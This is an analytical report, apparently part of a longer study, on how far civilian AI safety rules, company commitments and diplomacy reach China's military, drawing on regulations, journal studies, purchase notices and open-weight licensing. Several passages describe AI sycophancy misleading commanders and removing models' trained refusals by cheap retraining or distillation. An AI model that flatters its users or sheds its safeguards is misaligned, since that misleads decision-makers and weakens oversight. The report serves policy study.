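China's main regulation on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven civilian agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) limits the regulation to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

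The Measures do not mention the armed forces, but this definition excludes most military work. A system that a company builds for a PLA command post is not a service to the public, so the company has no duties under the Measures for that system. The exclusion depends on who receives the service, so it applies equally to private startups and state-owned arms makers that sell to the PLA. A startup may already have a testing team, however, because it also serves the public.

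Companies that do serve the public must use lawful training data, set clear rules for the people who label it, and disclose which users and uses a service is for. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report the matter. They must also act against users who break the law, by warning them, limiting what they can do or cutting them off. This requirement does not extend to military customers. In the United States, Trump's June 2026 order does not let the Pentagon's suppliers cut off a system that troops depend on.

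The Measures could still affect military AI indirectly. Training a separate model for each customer is expensive, so a company may sell the PLA the model it already trained for the public, including its trained refusals. Those refusals would largely reflect Article 4, which prohibits content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. They may not prevent the model from being used to rank targets.

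Chinese safety testing has a similar emphasis. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organization Concordia AI, a government think tank reported in November 2025 that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign evaluations focus more on malicious intentions and the risks of the most advanced models. The think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tested 15 Chinese open-source coding models, and non-experts got working attack code in about a third of their attempts.

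Unlike the Measures, the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, mentions the military. Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA and that Xi chairs. English translations disagree about how far this takes military data outside the law. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the commission acts under "provisions separate from this Law". The Chinese text has 依据本法, "in accordance with this Law", and the English version in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, follows it. The commission therefore writes the rules itself but is supposed to base them on the law.

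Article 54 sets no deadline for these rules and does not require the commission to publish them. Under Article 53, the secrecy law applies whenever data involve state secrets. A contractor that labels drone footage for the PLA would therefore work largely under military and secrecy rules that outsiders may never see. Its ordinary business data stay under the Data Security Law, which requires companies to monitor risks and fix security flaws immediately. Even if the military rules are equally strict, they would cover only part of what makes an AI weapon safe, because data security helps against an enemy who tampers with training data but not against a model that produces wrong results from good data.

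AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers more risks than either of these texts but has less legal force. The national standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The official announcement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that it is not binding but expect Chinese agencies to turn parts of it into binding standards fairly quickly.

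The framework warns that AI could give extremists and terrorists knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it advises developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training sets. It also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In Sheehan and Singer's account, weapons come up only as something that criminals or terrorists might acquire with AI's help. Neither they nor the official announcement mentions use by armed forces.

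The advice on training data could affect the PLA if developers followed it. Retraining can remove a model's refusals and make the knowledge it already has available. But if a model was trained without missile data, a military unit would have to add that knowledge from its own documents. This would be a minor obstacle for an armed force with its own missile engineers.

The civilian rules continued to develop in 2026. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) covered version 3.0 of the framework in September and expert drafts of a national AI law in October. Version 3.0 also came from TC260, a civilian standards committee that is unlikely to set rules for weapons. A national law would be a better place to settle whether a company's safety duties still apply when it does defense work. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but by late 2025 AI Safety in China judged that the legislature was not treating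 it as urgent.

### Seventeen companies' promises

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises, which could in principle reach further than the regulations. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body connected to CAICT, published a set of safety commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has the full text, in which the companies promise to:

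- set up safety teams under a designated leader and manage risks throughout a model's life;
- have experts try to make models misbehave before each release or update;
- protect training data against poisoning and users' data against leaks;
- monitor and secure the hardware and software on which their models run;
- disclose what a model can do, which fields it suits and where it falls short;
- study the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the results.

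Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, iFlytek, SenseTime, Zhipu and DeepSeek. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. None of the state-owned defense groups is on the list.

The commitments don't mention military use, either to limit it or to exempt it. The signers promise to test large models in critical domains, which they list as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Their promise to test models before release is not confined to public services, so read literally it would cover a model for the PLA, but there is no public sign that any signer reads it that way. They also promise to explain which fields a model suits, but not to forbid any use. A published policy may give an American lab something to negotiate over with the Pentagon, but these commitments would give a Chinese lab very little.

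There is little evidence on whether companies have complied with these commitments, which are easily confused with a similar set from the Seoul AI summit earlier in 2024. Zhipu was at first the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, found that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but that finding does not cover the December ones. Several companies, including DeepSeek, reportedly published accounts in July 2025 of how they had carried out the December commitments, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

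That same month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, organizers restated the commitments and expanded them slightly, adding more on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because the new text may have been a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. In February 2026, China Daily still gave the number of companies as 17.

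China's leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations around the conference. If so, a lab that tests its models because a regulator requires it has little reason to run the same tests for a customer outside the civilian rules, unless the customer asks for them.

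### What China tells other governments

China's diplomats have long argued that people must control weapons. In 2021 China presented a position paper on military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a 2025 Chinese submission to the United Nations on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, summarizes the 2021 paper, which covered strategic security, military policy, law and ethics, technical safety, research and operations, risk control, rule-making and international cooperation.

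In the 2025 submission, China says that humans must always bear final responsibility and must control the "relevant weapon systems". It says that major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage, and that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral damage. China also wants governments to assess risks in advance, train personnel and take measures to reduce risk, provided this does not hinder innovation.

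"Control" is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sounds stricter. The Chinese wording doesn't specify which weapon systems are relevant or how closely a person must control them. The Pentagon has at least published design, training and testing requirements to accompany its wording.

A Chinese white paper on arms control from November 27, 2025 comes somewhat closer to a working rule. According to AI Safety in China, it calls for human control of military AI, along with quality-control and risk-response mechanisms. A program office could turn quality control into a test that a weapon has to pass. But the white paper sets out China's approach to international arms control and does not itself create these mechanisms.

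In 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a joint declaration, but China and the United States did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of remarks by its delegate, Li Chijiang. Li repeated that weapons must remain under human control and promised China would avoid an arms race and keep its policy transparent. Li also said China would continue to advance "military intelligentization", the official term for bringing AI into the armed forces.

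The published reasons for the refusal come from Jin Liang, a reporter at *Beijing Daily*, and may not be the government's own. Jin wrote that China found "responsible use" vague, feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. The United States, in Jin's account, wanted to protect its lead and freedom of action. Jin also wrote that neither country could verify what its rivals were doing, and that both considered the declaration too weak to be worth signing. These reasons partly conflict, since a declaration with no practical force would not have constrained anyone's weapons.

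China's delegate defended human control at the same meeting, so the refusal is poor evidence that China opposes it. The refusal suggests that official statements about control were not a step toward shared rules in this case. China and the United States both refused despite having very different institutions, so differences in how they buy AI are unlikely to explain the refusals.

### What military researchers write for each other

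Chinese specialists discuss the problems of military AI in more detail than the diplomats do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", removed irrelevant results, and read the remaining 130 articles in full. The study concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI.

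Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 list no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals that the PLA, the defense industry or other state bodies manage.

The sample shows what kinds of worry exist but not how common they are, because articles that discuss obstacles will sound worried and the search terms were more likely to find writers who study deterrence and escalation. Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacked it, since open criticism can damage an author's career. This is a reasonable way to read cautious authors, but it may mistake some ordinary research proposals for complaints.

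Many authors doubt that soldiers can trust current AI. They write that officers may ignore a system's advice because neural networks are hard to explain, while others warn that officers may rely on it too much. Models may fail when battlefield conditions change, or when an enemy feeds them inputs designed to fool them. Some authors point out that AI cannot tell combatants from civilians. Others fear that people will lose control of a system during a crisis and that the fighting will escalate. Even so, the authors generally favor building AI weapons because they see AI as China's best chance of catching up with the United States.

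China's armed forces also have little combat data because China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some authors consider exercises too small and too mild to make up for this. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy write that some military data exist only on paper. Several authors suggest working with commercial data companies under military-civil fusion, which they expect to cut costs and improve training data. Bresnick reports no author who also wants to adopt those companies' safety practices.

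Chinese military writers also complain that military standards are weak. Developers build combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", in the words of one article, and standards for intelligent weapons are at an early stage. The writers worry mainly that drones, sensors and networks from different makers may not work together. But missing standards also make safety testing harder, since testers have no agreed measure of what counts as good enough.

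The authors agree that soldiers will not trust AI weapons without test and evaluation. They write that an autonomous weapon cannot be tested in every situation it might meet, that tests are expensive, and that some tests are dangerous. They propose standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, special facilities for uncrewed equipment, and tests of each component before tests of the whole system. A drone, for example, would have to pass tests on its own and then again as part of a swarm.

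Most of these complaints concern norms that are useful in the narrow military sense, though civilian deaths and accidental escalation are partial exceptions. Bresnick found that the doubts about trustworthy AI largely matched the Pentagon's. That fits the view that usefulness decides which norms survive, although the evidence here covers what people write, not what programs do.

Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, so it can contain little about the language models that both militaries have since begun to use.

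### The army's newspaper on machines and commanders

On June 9, 2026, *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, published an article about AI sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its users even when they are plainly wrong. According to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the article called sycophancy a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems, and attributed it to the way developers train models on human feedback.

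If a commander who already favors an attack asks a model for an assessment, the model may play down the evidence against attacking and leave out the alternatives. The article warned of miscalculation, heavier losses and collateral damage, and noted that generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

Researchers at universities and commercial labs had already studied sycophancy for several years, so the article is fairly good evidence that a civilian safety idea has entered Chinese military discussion through shared methods and reading. But no public evidence shows that a PLA program tests its models for sycophancy.

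Statements in *PLA Daily* that human commanders make the final decision, or are responsible for it, have become much more common. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found 45 with such statements in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim used keywords and nearby phrases and did not classify the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain wording appeared.

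Articles about AI also rose over the same period, from 967 to 2,513 a year. There were about five affirmations of human command per hundred AI articles in 2018 and six in 2025, so most of the increase in affirmations reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI. Still, the rate did not fall, as one would expect it to have done if the PLA were quietly preparing to drop its promise of human command.

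The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This argument does not require a person to choose every target. Articles on autonomy accept that commanders may delegate limited decisions to machines as long as the commanders can intervene. A weapon that selects its own targets under supervision could meet both this standard and the Pentagon's directive.

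Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers is straining the promise. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the PLA's last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are gone, leaving Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he does not trust, while the army's newspaper insists that commanders are irreplaceable.

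The removals are documented, but Lim infers the motive. Corruption or political rivalry could explain the purges, and the PLA was pursuing military AI long before 2026. Removing experienced generals also does not transfer their decisions to a machine. A more likely problem is that inexperienced officers who fear punishment will remain formally in charge but approve whatever the system recommends. Some writers Bresnick cites had already warned about such overreliance, and a sycophantic model would make it worse by confirming what the officers' superiors seemed to want.

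### Genuine concern or signaling

The PLA may have developed its own concern about AI safety, without much help from commercial AI companies. The best evidence is the journal articles, which are written in Chinese for other specialists and make specific complaints, such as the lack of test datasets for missiles. Such complaints are unlikely to be meant to impress foreign diplomats. Bresnick also considers it unlikely that the specialists deliberately misrepresent the technology to one another.

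The other reading is that these texts are signaling or academic debate, with no proven effect on weapons. This fits the diplomatic papers best, since China can call for human control at the UN without changing any procedures. It fits *PLA Daily* less clearly. The paper is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission and its natural audience is officers, so its articles show what the leadership is willing to have them read. Lim treats the repeated promises as evidence of an institutional commitment but not of sincerity. The journal articles may also reflect self-interest, since researchers who call for new test facilities may hope to run them.

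The concern among engineers is probably genuine, but Bresnick does not claim that the authors or their views have any influence within the PLA. None of these texts identifies a weapon that the PLA delayed, redesigned or canceled because of a safety worry. They are not Chinese equivalents of the Pentagon's directive, which program managers have to follow.

Censorship and secrecy could bias the evidence in either direction. Authors may censor themselves, and the state can remove whole publications, so the journals may understate the PLA's problems. They may also overstate them, because the people who know most about Chinese weapons cannot publish what they know. An academic may complain that a testing standard is missing when a classified office has already written one. When Bresnick's study came out, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare. It has not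 published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 either, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

Purchase notices are stronger evidence than speeches or journal articles, because a supplier that cannot meet a requirement in a notice may lose the sale.

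## What the Chinese military's purchasing records show

The PLA buys some of its AI through public tenders. A military unit posts a request for proposals, companies and universities bid, and the PLA publishes an award notice with the winner's name and usually the price. If Chinese weapons programs impose safety norms on their suppliers, the requests for proposals are the most likely place to find them, for instance as a required test, a maximum error rate or a rule that an operator must confirm each target. Award notices contain few such terms, but they show whether the PLA buys from civilian firms, which may have safety practices to pass on, or from the state-owned groups that have long armed it.

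### How researchers build the datasets

The largest public datasets come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. Two newer CSET studies cover 2023 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 requests for proposals.

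Both teams began with a long list of Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "swarm" and "target recognition". For the award notices, McFaul and colleagues then ran a second keyword test on the project titles and had an OpenAI language model judge each notice against a written definition. Where the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. The broad definition covers AI software, hardware that may run it, and the collection or labeling of data, but excludes anything medical. The count therefore includes drones, training simulators and data systems, and many of the contracts have nothing to do with weapons.

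The keyword list also includes "human in the loop", "explainable" and "traceability". The researchers used these words only to find AI notices and do not report how many notices contained them, so their inclusion in the list does not show that the PLA demands these features.

The public records omit classified purchases and most major weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system, which the PLA has usually bought from state-owned groups without competition. A company that does well on a public contract may later win nonpublic ones, so the public record may cover an early prototype while a nonpublic contract covers the version that troops use. Any serious testing requirement would probably appear in the nonpublic contract.

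Outsiders also cannot check the requests. The documents are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues quote from them without citing individual notices. They used a language model to translate the requests but consulted the Chinese text for the ones they analyzed.

Ownership is the hardest thing to establish, because McFaul and colleagues rely on company disclosures. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, counts as a nontraditional vendor. Its founder had been deputy director of a design institute at a state-owned aircraft group, and two provincial-level governments soon invested large sums in the company. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001 combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned groups supplying a complete military system. But Tengden's background and funding resemble those of the state-owned groups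 more than those of a software startup.

### Who wins the contracts

The award notices name 1,560 winning organizations. McFaul and colleagues researched only the 338 that won at least twice, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations. The type of the remaining 1,200 or more, which won only once, is unknown. Of the repeat winners, 243 (nearly three-quarters) are nontraditional vendors. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

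The money went elsewhere, as the figures for repeat winners show. They cover only contracts with a published price.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors received about a quarter of the money that researchers can trace to a type of supplier, and state-owned enterprises received more than three-fifths. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation alone won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20. Research institutions won 423 contracts, nearly half of which went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons.

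The bidding figures suggest some competition. All three types of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so the real success rates are lower and may differ more between types.

The PLA's AI purchases seem to be growing. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so only May to December can be compared fairly. In those months McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, and the total value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The PLA may have bought more AI, or it may have published a larger share of its purchases.

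The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that include a price, out of 2,857, total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. DIU's prototype contracts in fiscal 2024 averaged about $5 million, nearly 20 times as much. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure includes routine equipment and the American one does not. Still, a supplier competing for a $256,000 contract has little power to tell the PLA how it may use the product. Most of the nontraditional vendors are also small companies, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum that shareholders have committed to invest), all but six are nontraditional vendors. These vendors are the most likely to have habits from civilian markets, but because most are small, they have less power than other suppliers to insist on them.

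iFlytek Digital is the nearest the award notices come to linking China's voluntary safety commitments with military software. Its former parent, iFlytek, signed those commitments in December 2024. iFlytek sold its stake in 2021, but the ultimate owners afterwards included iFlytek executives. The PLA hired iFlytek Digital to build a speech-processing and translation system and an "auxiliary decision-support system", among other things. Whether iFlytek Digital tests its models for the PLA in the way that iFlytek promised is unknown, and the promise may not bind it at all.

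The award notices show that the PLA pays for testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to develop a module for analyzing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, along with an environment for verifying it. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets, and McFaul and colleagues think this may help stress-test how drones find their targets. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won a contract for measures and models to verify how well sensors perform on its Rainbow-4 drone.

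These contracts suggest that the PLA is acting on the complaints about missing test methods that Chinese specialists published between 2020 and 2022. They also point to a way civilian methods could reach weapons, because Tsinghua and Beijing Jiaotong are civilian universities with their own research communities. But a contract for a testing tool does not show that any weapon had to pass a test. A state-owned drone maker sold the PLA the same kind of work, so interest in testing does not seem to depend on the type of supplier.

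### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposals contain more detail than award notices. Probasco and colleagues concentrated on requests involving command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. Their account is therefore less complete on the machines that carry out attacks than on the software that informs them.

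American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concern damage assessment. Units asked for software to spot camouflaged personnel, to detect submarines from underwater sound, and to combine satellite radar, optical images and video. Some requests were meant to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and others to improve torpedo homing.

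None of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is for software that can tell civilians from combatants, although some Chinese specialists have written that AI cannot do this. The omission is weak evidence, because the study quotes only some of the requests. Some units wanted to map routine ship traffic from the signals that most vessels broadcast. That could help an officer recognize a merchant ship, but the requests describe it as a way to monitor the sea.

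The PLA also wants software that supports commanders' decisions. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for systems to predict political events from news and social media, or to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees such systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which lends some support to Lim's argument about Xi and the commanders he distrusts.

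Probasco and colleagues did not record which requests called for testing, reliability, explainability or human control, so readers cannot tell from their paper whether the PLA includes such safety requirements. They also did not count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks at once.

A few performance requirements appear in passing. A request for a battlefield cloud network called for communications with "high reliability". Some units wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million that could identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 percent accuracy. A request for deepfake detection included three benchmark datasets, which would let the buyer measure how well the system worked. These requirements are ordinary, and most concern surveillance. They fit the view that militaries keep the norms that make their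 equipment work, but a handful of quotations from 9,000 documents is weak evidence.

Many requests give the supplier only three to six months to deliver. Because of these short deadlines and the small budgets, Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is buying prototypes and may expect many of them to fail. Short deadlines may not harm safety if the PLA runs longer tests before fielding anything, but nobody outside the PLA knows whether it does. DIU's director also measures the time from solicitation to first fielding in months, so the two militaries have reached a similar pace through quite different institutions.

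Many requests also require bidders to have at least three years of operating experience, which keeps the newest companies from bidding. The military can still get their models through older contractors. For example, some requests in the dataset were for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. An older contractor can bid and install a model that DeepSeek has published for anyone to download.

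### Commercial models on isolated networks

Newer purchase notices name the commercial models that PLA units want. A congressional report made the notices public on November 20, 2026. Two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, released the report together, according to the select committee's accompanying statement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The list below is based on a news agency's account of the findings, IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

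| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, where staff could adapt the models |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on an internal network |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
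| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where staff practice on computer systems |

Only the command system and the cyber range come close to being weapons programs. The notice for the range called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but a range is for practice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The May document was a request for comments, so the PLA may not have bought anything yet.

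The requirements that IANS reports concern what a model can do and where it runs. In May, the PLA required all four model families to work entirely on a network without internet access. None of the reported requirements concerns a model's refusals, its testing or human approval of its output.

The committees set out to investigate American companies that use Chinese models, not the PLA's safety practices. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring those models from federal contract work. Evidence that the PLA uses the same models strengthens their case. The select committee had already taken a side in December 2025, when it asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

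Evidence beyond the committees also supports the central claim. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected were for DeepSeek's models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others.

The committees' finding about Zhipu is less certain. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is understood to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. According to IANS, they did not describe what the visitors discussed.

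Such a channel could carry safety norms as well as technical help. Zhipu has signed voluntary safety commitments, and its engineers could explain to military visitors where a model fails. They could also help the visitors remove the model's refusals, or the visitors might only have been looking at products. The finding justifies looking for direct cooperation between a Chinese AI lab and the PLA, but it does not prove that any took place.

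IANS reported no response from Zhipu or the Chinese government to the November findings. Two months earlier, American security agencies had made a related accusation, that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had copied capabilities from American models. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that China's foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance.

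### Why open weights cut off the supplier

A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for forbidden uses, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once and withdraw the model altogether. It can do these things only because every customer request passes through its computers.

Once anyone can download a model's weights (its trained parameters), the company loses all of this and can rely only on its license. To enforce the license, it would have to discover the violation, identify the user and find a court willing to act. A Chinese company that wanted to stop the PLA would have to sue its own country's army over a use that the army can classify as secret.

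Tracing a model is difficult even in civilian business. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees had to request documents and briefings to learn how a few American companies used Chinese models. Airbnb told them it ran customized Qwen models on computers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

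The PLA can use Qwen on the same terms. A notice that names DeepSeek or Qwen is therefore evidence that a PLA unit wants the model, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba agreed to supply it or even knew about the notice. Any contract may be with a third company that installs the model. That company could monitor the system and fix faults in the surrounding software, but it did not train the model and may not understand why the model fails.

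Military networks would keep most model makers out even if the models' weights were closed, as happened with the Navy's mine-hunting drones. But a maker with a contract can ask for failure reports or send engineers with security clearances.

Meta's experience shows how little a license can do by itself to prevent military use of a model. The acceptable-use policy for its Llama models prohibited such use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta responded that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and violated its policy, but it could not take back the copy the researchers had used. Days later, Meta made an exception to the policy for American national security agencies and their contractors.

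ChatBIT appeared in a research paper, so it shows that people close to the PLA could ignore Meta's license, but not that troops used the model. Recorded Future, however, judged that the PLA and the defense industry had very likely used Meta models in intelligence tools.

The license for DeepSeek's early models, dated October 2023, also banned all military use. The ban does not seem to have deterred the PLA. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied all date from before 2025, when the ban was still in force, and in some of them the PLA asked for DeepSeek's models. In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT license, a short standard text that allows any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. It later moved its main V3 model to the same license, so the ban no longer applied by the time of the 2026 notices.

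DeepSeek's ban shows that a Chinese company has written a use restriction stricter than anything in the voluntary commitments of 2024. No public evidence connects the ban's removal to the PLA. Permissive licenses attract developers, so a company that wants its model widely used has a commercial reason to adopt one. Government policy also encourages open release. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". By the same policy, leaders who want Chinese models to spread abroad also supply their own military with models whose makers cannot interfere.

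Some newer licenses are stricter again, this time about money, and require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A company that writes such a term evidently thinks it can enforce it against a business with revenue and a legal department. A military network has no revenue to claim, and the company has no way to find out about the use.

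A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing, which even the PLA's small contracts could cover. Judging by the notice for the cyber range, the PLA has a reason to do this, since a model that refused to help with attacks would be of little use there. No public record shows whether the PLA has removed refusals from any model, or whether the models it wants refuse such requests often enough to matter.

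### Training on American models' outputs

Researchers can also obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on text the first one produced. This practice, called distillation, is common in the industry, and companies often use it on their own models. The dispute between China and the United States is over distilling another company's model without permission.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

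One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

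Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China and monitors for policy violations. The North University paper suggests that such controls can fail even when the company keeps the model's weights private. Once researchers have the outputs, Anthropic is in the same position as Meta, because someone has broken its rules and it has no access to the resulting system. Unlike Meta, it had a chance to notice while the researchers were still using its model.

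A distilled model may retain less of the original model's safety training than a downloaded copy would. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the argument is plausible because a model trained on summaries of computer code learns to summarize code, and nothing in those summaries would train it to refuse a dangerous request. Any refusals would come mainly from the Chinese model the researchers started with.

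Some of the work Reuters reviewed relates more directly to weapons. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone. The drone could then analyze live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even with its communications cut. At the Academy of Military Sciences, researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. Reuters does not name an American model in describing either project, so the descriptions are evidence that distillation has military value, but not that the researchers copied an American model.

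If the drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can review what it has recognized before it acts. The PLA could still keep a person in charge by having the drone hold fire until the link returns, or by having someone approve targets before launch, but a description of an image-processing model does not show which orders the drone would follow.

How much the PLA has gained from American outputs is disputed. China has rejected the American accusations and says that US firms do similar things, and Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model this way. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment. The papers are better evidence than the accusations, since the researchers described their own work, but a published experiment can be far from a fielded system. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are also old models, and the Chinese models in the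 PLA's 2026 notices are far more capable. A unit that can download one of those has less reason to copy an American one.

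## What Pentagon contracts with AI labs say

A PLA unit that downloads one of DeepSeek's models needs nothing more from DeepSeek. The Pentagon has to sign a contract to use the leading American models, because the companies that make them keep the weights private. The contract gives each company a chance to write in its safety norms.

### The agreements of 2025

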